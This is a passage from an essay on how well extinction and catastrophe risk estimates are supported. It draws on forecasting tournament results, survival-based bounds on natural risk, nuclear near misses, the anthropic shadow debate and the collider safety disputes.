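The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament makes it possible to compare the two groups. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's notice of the results. The resolved questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of tournament participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A participant with that accuracy would rank at about the 3rd percentile.

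Some of this gap probably reflects effort, since tournament participants had months to work on their forecasts and could read each other's arguments, while the public only took a survey. But the public's 5% estimate for extinction also came from surveys, so it has the same limitation. Given both groups' records so far, the tournament experts' 6% deserves more weight than the public's 5%, but those records don't show whether either estimate is too high or too low.

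Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute says the simple methods did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

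Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
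| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But faster general progress in AI probably caused all four surprises. If we treat them as a single surprise and use the averages, the results favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The right figure is probably between these two.

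The superforecasters did better on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate only about AI. The AI results therefore don't show that experts have better judgment in general.

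The AI results give a reason to think that some of the 2022 estimates of AI risk were too low. But benchmark results are much stronger evidence of how capable AI is becoming than of whether capable AI would kill everyone, so a forecaster who expected slow progress may not need to raise their estimate much. Suppose someone gave a 40% chance that AI far more capable than people would exist by 2100, and a 1% chance that it would then cause extinction. If they became certain that such AI was coming, their overall estimate would rise from 0.4% to only 1%. It would rise further if they also thought that faster progress left less time to make AI safe.

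### Short-range skill and long-run forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of any of the long-run risks it examined. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about extinction, so they had no shared view that would deserve extra weight.

There are at least two possible explanations. The 38 questions may be too few to identify the best forecasters reliably, so luck could be hiding a real correlation. Or skill at predicting the next two or three years may have little to do with judging the chance of something unprecedented by 2100. Either way, the results give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1% or the experts' 6%.

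The superforecasters' older record doesn't settle the matter either. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, describe the forecasting tournaments, sponsored by US intelligence agencies, where superforecasters earned their reputation. Over four years and more than 400 questions, their research programme's error scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'. But the organisers deliberately chose questions about events that seemed to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues say that nobody had tested whether the same methods produce forecasters who can handle very unlikely events, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the advantage to shrink as events become rarer.

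Their rough figures for forecasting skill help show why. A superforecaster who raises the alarm about half of the events that go on to happen will also raise it about 16% of those that don't. An ordinary forecaster who catches half of the events will raise false alarms about 31% of those that don't happen. If half of all the events happen, about 76% of the superforecaster's alarms will be correct, compared with 62% of the ordinary forecaster's. If only one event in 1,000 happens, almost all of both forecasters' alarms will be false, and only about one in 320 of the superforecaster's and one in 620 of the ordinary forecaster's will be correct.

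The scoring method also matters, because the Brier score used in these tournaments barely distinguishes between small probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.0025 and someone who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001, both almost perfect. If it does happen, they score about 0.90 and 1.00, although the first forecaster thought it 50 times as likely. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score for rare events, which gives the second forecaster more than twice the first one's penalty when the event happens.

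Since direct tests are so hard, researchers have looked for other signs of who is likely to be right, such as how well forecasters predict each other's answers. In both of the tournament's groups, the forecasters who did this best gave much lower estimates of extinction risk than those who did it worst. This supports the lower estimates if the skill is a good sign of accuracy about the distant future.

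The main reason to trust skill at predicting others is that people who have it also tend to make more accurate short-range forecasts. If a general forecasting ability explained both skills and also led people to the right answer about extinction, accurate short-range forecasters should have given lower estimates of extinction, as people who predict others well did. But those who were more accurate on the 38 questions didn't give lower estimates. These findings can all be true, because the correlations are weak enough that two of them don't imply the third. Still, the результат weakens the case for using skill at predicting others to choose between estimates of extinction.

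The low estimates could also reflect people's tendency to assume that others share their views. That would fit the finding by Karger and colleagues that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. But it may not be the whole explanation. People who assumed agreement should have predicted others best if their own estimates were close to one of the two groups' medians, 1% or 6%. The superforecasters who were best at predicting others gave only 0.4%. This is weak evidence for the method, because the group contained fewer than 20 people.

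Researchers could test the explanation by looking at people with unusually low estimates. If people who put the risk at one in a million predict others' estimates as badly as people who put it at 40%, good scores mostly reflect having ordinary opinions. If the people with low estimates predict well, they probably understand the disagreement better.

### How many forecasts a test needs

The most direct test of whether someone can judge small probabilities is to collect their forecasts of many unlikely events and count how many happen. If n events are independent and each has probability p, the chance that none of them happens is (1 − p)^n. For 60 events with a 5% chance each, this is

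0.95^60 ≈ 0.046.

If a forecaster gives 5% to 60 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives the number of forecasts needed for a result that surprising:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Probability given to each event | Forecasts needed, if no event happens |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
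| 1 in 15 million | about 45 million |

The tournament's resolved questions fall well short of this. Even if all 38 events had been independent and a 5% forecast for each had been correct, there would have been a 14% chance that none of them happened. More questions will resolve in 2030, but many of them depend on the same few trends.

Showing that forecasts are too low takes much less evidence than showing that they are too high, provided that some of the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 60 independent events a 0.1% chance and is right, the chance that two or more happen is only about 0.2%. Two shuttle losses were enough to discredit the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. But if all 135 flights had returned safely, that would not have discredited the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, because at that risk there was a 26% chance of no losses. Without a disaster, a forecaster who is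 too worried can therefore go uncorrected for a long time, and one who is too relaxed may look excellent.

These calculations all assume that the events are independent. At Fukushima, a single tsunami led to three meltdowns, and counting them as three separate failures would exaggerate the evidence against the engineers' estimate. Likewise, if 60 forecasts concern wars between countries in the same alliance system, one period of good diplomacy could prevent all 60 wars and make the forecaster look far too pessimistic. To test forecasts of 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 possible events with different causes. Asking 3,000 people about the same event would still produce only one outcome.

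## What history and human survival show

For extinction from natural causes, the past provides the thousands of separate trials that forecasting tournaments lack. *Homo sapiens* has survived about 200,000 years of asteroids, eruptions, ice ages and diseases, and each year counts as a trial because the species could have died out in it.

### A ceiling on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turn this record into a limit on the risk. They assume that natural hazards threaten the species at a constant yearly rate μ, so its chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is

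e^(−0.000069 × 200,000) = e^(−13.8) ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it is about one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below the higher rate and probably below the lower one. Over a century, the two limits come to about 0.7% and 0.1%.

The one-in-a-million figure is the chance that humans would have survived this long if the extinction rate were that high, not the chance that the rate is that high. Overwhelming independent evidence could still justify believing in a high rate, but nobody has such evidence. At most about 1.8 in every million mammal species die out each year, or 0.018% a century. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years. Of the hazards that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked, only the smaller supervolcanic eruptions may happen more often than once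 in 14,000 to 20,000 years. Humans survived Toba, the most severe eruption of the past 2 million years.

Counting from an earlier date lowers the upper limit on natural risk. If we count from the oldest fossil that may belong to our species, about 315,000 years ago, the risk is probably below 1 in 137,000 a year. If we count the whole genus *Homo*, about 2 million years, it is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. However, the further back we go, the less our ancestors resembled us.

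If natural hazards alone posed a 5% risk each century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.95^2000, or about 3 in 10^45. An estimate of several percent must therefore rest almost entirely on human-made hazards. Even the superforecasters' 1% by 2100 is too high for natural hazards alone, which almost certainly pose a risk below 0.6% over those 78 years. A survey participant who answered 5% while thinking of an asteroid had no good basis for that estimate, even if 5% is the right total.

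### What the ceiling leaves out

The calculation applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Some natural risks may have risen, since air travel can spread a disease that would once have died out in one valley, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The ceiling is still useful in such cases. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year would have to show that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous, or at least 870 times under the lowest ceiling.

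*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports a broader caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the estimate ignores how natural threats interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Unlike hunter-gatherers, modern societies depend on electricity grids, fertiliser factories and imported grain.

Humanity's long survival also doesn't show that the risk of a global catastrophe is low, because a disaster can kill a large share of humanity and still leave many survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population, and that epidemics following European colonisation killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. The tournament experts' estimate of a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and the superforecasters' estimate of 9% could both be consistent with that long survival.

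### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Nuclear weapons have a much shorter history. No country has used one in war since August 1945, 81 years ago. If the yearly chance p of nuclear use is constant and the years are independent, 81 quiet years have a 5% chance when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036.

At the 95% level, the record is therefore compatible with a risk of nuclear weapon use of up to about 3.6% a year, which would make use within the next century almost certain. But it is just as compatible with a tiny risk. In *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*, Rethink Priorities combined historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate the risk of such an exchange at about 0.38% a year. The chance of getting from the first Soviet test in 1949 to today without an exchange would be about 75% at that rate, and 99% at a rate of 0.01%. Going that long without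 one is therefore only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, although the two rates differ by a factor of 38.

Even a rough estimate of the risk of nuclear war would be useful. The cryptographer Martin Hellman points out that a risk of 1 in 100 million a year would be acceptable, while at 1% a year a child born today would more likely than not live to see a nuclear war. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that we can't tell 1% a year from 2%, but can still set upper and lower limits. For example, the risk is clearly below 1% a day, because at that rate war would be almost certain within a year. The absence of nuclear war so far can only help set the upper limit, since it is also compatible with a risk of zero.

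The assumption of independent years is also doubtful. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues that when leaders see the danger growing, they try to reduce it, often in private, so an apparent slide toward war may correct itself. It recommends relative claims, such as "more than yesterday", instead of statistical probabilities. That may be good advice during a crisis, but relative claims can't show whether an estimate of 5% is too high.

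### Near misses

We may learn more about the risk of nuclear war from near misses than from another quiet year. In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Lewis, Williams and colleagues list 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which they think a country came close to using nuclear weapons. In November 1979, staff at the North American air defence command mistook an exercise tape for a real attack, and seven months later a faulty computer chip caused another alert. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In January 1995, a research rocket launched from Norway alarmed the Russian military.

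Lewis and her colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, because on several occasions individuals prevented disaster by ignoring protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded nearly the opposite. He thinks the people in charge were almost always careful and most of the incidents came nowhere near war. Historians can disagree in this way even about a single event, such as an officer correctly dismissing a false alarm, because they can attribute the outcome either to luck in who was on duty when the machine failed or to the value of having a person check it.

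It might seem that a longer list of near misses would mean a higher risk. But suppose each had the same chance c of leading to nuclear use. With 13 cases, the chance of getting through them all falls to 5% when c is about 21%, so the peace is compatible with a chance of up to 21% per case. Spread over 81 years, that is

13 × 0.21 / 81 ≈ 3.4% a year,

almost the same limit as before. With Tertrais's 49 cases, c could be at most about 6%, and the yearly limit would be 3.6%. Adding cases lowers the chance that each one could have had, but it leaves the limit on the yearly risk about where it was.

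The dispute is therefore mainly about how dangerous each incident was, rather than how many there were. If each of the 13 cases had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear use, the yearly risk averaged about 1.6%, compared with about 0.016% if each had a 0.1% chance. To choose between these figures, researchers have to work out what else would have had to go wrong for each case to end in nuclear use.

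Close calls are also hard to count. Four of the 13 cases happened in October and November 1962, most of them as part of the Cuban missile crisis, so it is debatable whether they are separate chances of war. The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that secrecy leaves lists of close calls biased and incomplete. He suggests that a fuller list could help establish a lower limit on the risk, since the true number of close calls is presumably higher than the known one. Lewis and colleagues likewise warn that the lack of known incidents in China and North Korea does not prove safety. But Bennett's lower limit also requires a defensible minimum chance of war per incident, because any number of harmless alarms would add nothing to the risk.

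President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if even one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, Kennedy's odds would make that year's extinction risk more than four times their highest limit for the yearly risk from natural causes. The one in 1,000 is only an assumption. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, also allows that Kennedy's estimate may have been too pessimistic and questions how serious the threat was. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the crisis. If he is right, most of the danger fell within a few weeks, and a yearly average overstates the risk in ordinary years and greatly understates it in a crisis.

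### Whether survivors can learn from their survival

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that our survival can be misleading evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to record an event that killed everyone. The anthropic shadow is their name for the events that we couldn't find in our own past. They think it leads scientists to underestimate hazards they judge largely from traces left on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

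In their example, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million-year period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Given that humanity survived the period, the probability that an eruption occurred is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11,

or about 9%. Survivors who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would be too low by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the event, the larger the factor becomes, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence at all in estimates for events that are certain to kill everyone.

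Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this problem undermines their limits on natural risk. They assumed that after humans appear, some further step, such as language or science, must happen before anyone can study the past. If this step happens by chance at a constant rate, however low, the limits rise from about 0.1% and 0.7% a century to at most about 0.2% and 0.8%. In a very dangerous world, most species would die out before developing science, and the few that developed it would usually do so early, so their past would be shorter than ours.

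The ceiling would be invalid only if science could almost never develop in much less than 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because human groups developed at very different speeds. Some Africans made advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. He imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth where eruptions could have ended all life, and Jill, who lives safely on Mars and knows everything Jack knows about Earth's history. Jill can use Earth's survival as evidence in the ordinary way. Jack's only extra information is that he is Jack, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so he should reach the same estimate as Jill. Jack couldn't have discovered a fatal eruption in his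 past, but what he should believe depends only on the evidence he actually has.

According to Thomas, the factor of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors of a dangerous world would usually find, but it doesn't account for how rarely such a world has survivors. Suppose a species has survived 22 periods and finds traces of two eruptions, a frequency of 1 in 11. This history is about 5,000 times as likely if the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 per period as it is if the chance is 1 in 2. The species had a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each eruption in either case, so the deadliness of the eruptions doesn't affect the comparison, and the survivors should trust the frequency they found.

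Thomas makes a similar objection to the tests by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They took it as given that humans lasted long enough to become scientists, and asked what the rest of the record adds. But lasting that long is evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes it, he gets the same limits as the original calculation.

His argument relies on a view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, and he acknowledges that philosophers dispute it. In the comments on Rose's post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which discusses Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden suggests that a real shadow effect might remain if people reasoned as though they could only have lived at their own stage of a civilisation's history. He finds this assumption strange, and another commenter doubts that anyone has defended it.

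If Thomas is right, the upper limit on the risk of natural extinction holds, and the frequency of past disasters is a fair guide to hazards that haven't changed. A short record without disasters still doesn't show that the risk is zero. Even if the anthropic shadow were real, it would matter little for nuclear weapons, because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them. The nuclear peace is weak evidence of low risk mainly because it has been short.

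### Warnings that failed and warnings that came true

We can also judge today's warnings by what happened after earlier ones. The best-known failure is *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million people that decade. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests, and the world's population has more than doubled since. Ehrlich had written that no emergency programme could prevent the famines, so he can't claim that his warning averted them. As ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note, research increasingly suggests that the population will peak and start to fall within this century.

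Warnings about nuclear weapons have been wrong too. In 1960, the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow said that if the arms race continued, some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years. His certainty was mistaken, but someone who had given a 30% chance of nuclear use in that decade might have been right.

Before COVID-19, by contrast, many specialists warned of a pandemic. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The pandemic began within months. The World Health Organization later estimated that it caused almost 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, about 0.2% of humanity. The specialists were right about the kind of disaster, but their worst case was several times larger than that toll. Even 80 million deaths would be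 only a tenth of the tournament's threshold for a global catastrophe.

People sometimes prevent a predicted disaster by acting on the warning. In the 1970s, chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the gases. This prevented the worst damage, so the warning shouldn't be counted as a false alarm.

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to find out how often official precautions are false alarms. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and concluded that only four clearly were. One was the 1976 American campaign that vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists hadn't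 settled the question.

We can't infer from this that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. The sample left out precautions that nobody had criticised, and alarms that never led to regulation didn't count as regulatory mistakes. Officials usually act only after some evidence has accumulated, so these cases tended to have more evidence behind them than many predictions of disaster do. The study is a good reason to distrust lists of supposed false alarms, but it has little bearing on whether a 5% estimate for extinction is too high.

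### How the comparison class decides the answer

Today's warnings can be compared with past predictions of the end of the world, all of which failed. But those failures aren't thousands of independent pieces of evidence, because humanity's survival explains them all. Scientists' warnings about pandemics are another possible comparison, and they have a much better record, though for much smaller disasters.

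Human survival can support very different conclusions about extinction risk, depending on which years we count. The table uses the method applied to nuclear weapons above to give the highest constant risk of extinction compatible with survival at the 95% level.

| Years counted | Number of years | Highest yearly risk | Same risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the genus *Homo* appeared | 2 million | 0.00015% | 0.015% |
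| Since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 200,000 | 0.0015% | 0.15% |
| Since the Industrial Revolution began | about 250 | 1.2% | 70% |
| Since 1945 | 81 | 3.6% | 98% |

A risk of 5% a century is far above the limit in the first two rows, but both 5% and 50% are well within it in the last two. If the risk rose to 5% a century in 1945, humanity had a 96% chance of surviving until now, compared with 75% if it rose to 30%. Survival since 1945 therefore favours 5% over 30% by only about 1.3 to 1, so it is hardly any evidence that experts and the public aren't both underestimating the risk.

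Which row to use depends on whether the danger has stayed the same over time. Asteroids strike about as often as they did when our species appeared, so the long record suits them. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and scientists learned to engineer viruses decades later. AI systems able to overpower humanity have not existed yet, so there are no past years to count.

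## What makes an estimate well founded, hazard by hazard

An estimate can have other kinds of support when there are no past years to count. Researchers may have records of smaller or similar events, or a causal model that has passed tests and describes how one step of the disaster would lead to the next. The people making the estimate may have had feedback on many earlier judgements of the same sort. Separate methods may also give similar answers, which is the varied evidence Miller wants behind a consensus.

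The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the subject is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with clear feedback. Chess masters meet both conditions. Nobody has had feedback on a forecast of human extinction, so an expert's feeling that the risk is about 5% deserves little trust without other support.

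An estimate can be well founded without meeting all four conditions. An insurer with good accident records doesn't need a theory of why people crash. But an estimate that meets none of the conditions is a guess, however much the person making it knows about the subject.

### Asteroids

Asteroid impact comes closest to meeting all four. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of AI extinction probabilities in policy but accept asteroid estimates as an exception. They explain that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the energy rises. Extending that curve gives the frequency of impacts too rare for anyone to have seen. Scientists can also estimate the energy needed to cause a global catastrophe.

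Astronomers also search for the asteroids themselves. They have worked out the paths of about 95% of those more than 1 kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact by one that large in the coming century. Astronomers constantly test the orbital model by comparing each new sighting of a known asteroid with its predicted position.

Published figures for the largest impacts still vary. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, quote 1 in 10 million a year for an impact that could cause extinction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, quote about 1 in a billion a year for a large impact. Even the higher figure comes to 1 in 100,000 per century, which is 5,000 times smaller than 5%. Scientists are less sure what would happen after an impact, and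 some think people would survive even a 10-kilometre asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago. This uncertainty hardly affects the estimate, because the risk would be tiny even if every such impact killed everyone.

### Supervolcanoes, nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Geologists can find traces of past supervolcanic eruptions, but the record is patchy. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that eruptions as large as Toba happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years, or a chance of between 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000 per century. Researchers once thought that Toba nearly wiped out humanity, but newer evidence suggests otherwise, and volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone. The case for a low extinction risk therefore depends less on models of eruptions than on our species' long survival, which limits how high the risk from all natural hazards could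 be.

Even the probability of nuclear war is hard to estimate. Rowe and Beard cite a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% a year for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. At a constant rate, that implies anything from a 0.1% chance over a century to near certainty.

Scientists also disagree about how many people would die in a nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. One team that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite estimates that the resulting famine could kill over 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Another team expects much less soot and milder effects. On the first team's figures, even the smaller war would far exceed the tournament's threshold for a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins still think nuclear war is unlikely to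 cause extinction directly. The evidence therefore supports a substantial risk of catastrophe much better than it supports any particular estimate of the probability of extinction.

Researchers understand how diseases spread better than they understand how likely someone is to release an engineered pathogen on purpose. Epidemiologists have watched many natural diseases spread and can test their models on new outbreaks. There are also some data on accidents, and Rowe and Beard mention an analysis that used past laboratory infections to estimate the danger of experiments on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. But there are no such records for estimating how often someone will have both the ability and the wish to release a pathogen that could kill billions. The Aum Shinrikyo cult tried to weaponise anthrax in Japan, so such a wish isn't purely hypothetical, but a rate can't be estimated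 from one case.

Accordingly, expert opinions on this hazard differ widely. One team cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins considers extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, though not impossible, while Ord put it at 1 in 30 for the coming century. Existing models also would not cover some possible pathogens. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known life. The biologists think such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

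### Artificial intelligence

An engineer assessing a nuclear plant can start from an accident and work backwards to the failures that could cause it, many of which involve ordinary pumps and valves with known failure rates. For AI, researchers dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report from a workshop on the subject. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, so each estimate reflects one person's view of how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to control and how well governments will respond.

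Separate methods don't converge either. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was 5%, but according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. Forecasters get feedback about how quickly AI improves, but not about whether people can permanently lose control of it.

| Hazard | Frequency data | Tested causal model | Feedback on judgements | Methods that agree |
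|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Good | Good for impacts, weaker for deaths | Good for orbits | Yes, on a very low risk |
| Supervolcanoes | Patchy | Partial | Little | Partly |
| Nuclear war | Near misses only | Partial and disputed | Little | No |
| Engineered pandemics | Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents only | Good for spread, poor for attacks | Only on natural outbreaks | No |
| AI | None for loss of control | None | Only on AI progress | No |

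The ratings in the table are rough, but support is clearly weakest for the hazards that contribute most to the high estimates. Ord's total of one in six comes mainly from AI, at one in ten, and engineered pandemics. Weak support doesn't show that his total is too high, because a confident claim that these hazards pose little danger would also need good evidence.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

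A careful calculation can still give the wrong answer if it contains a mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that a report which puts a risk at one in a billion really gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. To get the actual risk, a reader has to allow for the chance that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

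Suppose the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The risk is then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The authors of the report could double-check every decimal place in their one-in-a-billion figure without changing the total noticeably.

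Ord and colleagues think that one in a thousand may understate the chance that the report is flawed. They cite a statistical model which suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. Correct calculations can also give a wrong answer if the model is wrong. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

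Ord and colleagues argue that almost any alternative to the report's figure will be higher, because although a mistake could mean that the true risk is lower, there is hardly any room below one in a billion. They also allow for error in their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should therefore take the report's figure at face value, the risk is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times that figure.

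The college graduates' second answer about extinction, 1 in 15 million, has this problem. Nothing suggests that they had an excellent argument for it. Even if they had one with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the risk of extinction if it were flawed would have to be below about 1 in 15,000 for the total risk to be that low.

An estimate of 5% is much less sensitive to mistakes than a minuscule one, and mistakes can move it either way. If the reasoning behind it has only an even chance of being sound, and the risk would be 0.1% were it unsound, the total risk is about 2.6%. If the risk would instead be 20%, the total is 12.5%. Both are within a factor of three of 5%. The possibility of error is therefore a strong objection to minuscule estimates, but not by itself a reason to raise or lower a 5% estimate.

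### The collider dispute

Physicists faced this problem before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000. Some people feared that its collisions might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert ordinary atoms into more of the same until they consumed the Earth. Two teams of physicists replied that theory made this extremely implausible, and that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. They used that survival to calculate upper limits on the risk.

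Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accepted that the theoretical arguments might be convincing but objected to how the teams described their upper limits on the risk. One team had put the risk over the collider's ten-year life below 1 in 50 million and called this safe. Kent replied that with a world population of 6 billion, a risk at that limit would mean 120 expected deaths, and that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He also noted that British rules on nuclear waste don't allow more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an accident that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Treating a threat to everyone at least as strictly would require a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year.

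The other team had said that its weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent gives the highest of these limits as about 1 in 10,000, while *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history of the collider disputes, gives it as 1 in 5,000. After Kent criticised the phrase, the team withdrew it and refined its calculations, which lowered the limits tenfold. Ord and colleagues mention that Kent also found errors in how versions of the first team's paper stated the probabilities. They argue that even if these were only typesetting mistakes, such errors show that a published risk estimate can be wrong.

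Kent's figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit, not a forecast. He stresses that the physicists calculated the highest risk consistent with the evidence, and that the true risk could be zero. He objects that people found the limit reassuring even though it allowed an unacceptable risk. The years without nuclear war also give only an upper limit on the risk of such a war.

Kent also describes an estimate with even less support. In an interview published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent found no basis for this figure in the scientific analysis. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large. Compton's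 colleagues had good reasons to think the test was safe, but he didn't derive his figure from those reasons.

The Brookhaven case shows how hard it is to find every flaw in an argument. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers pointed out that the safety analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed its destruction. Ord and colleagues consider this a serious flaw, but if Thomas's argument against the anthropic shadow is right, it may not have been one. Ord and colleagues also count about 30 steps in one team's calculation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far greater than the risk the team was trying to rule out.

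Using several separate arguments can reduce the risk of relying on one that is wrong. In 2008, physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably carry an electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If they neither evaporated nor carried a charge, any able to consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. These three aren't fully independent, because they share some of their physics, so the chance of them all failing would be higher.

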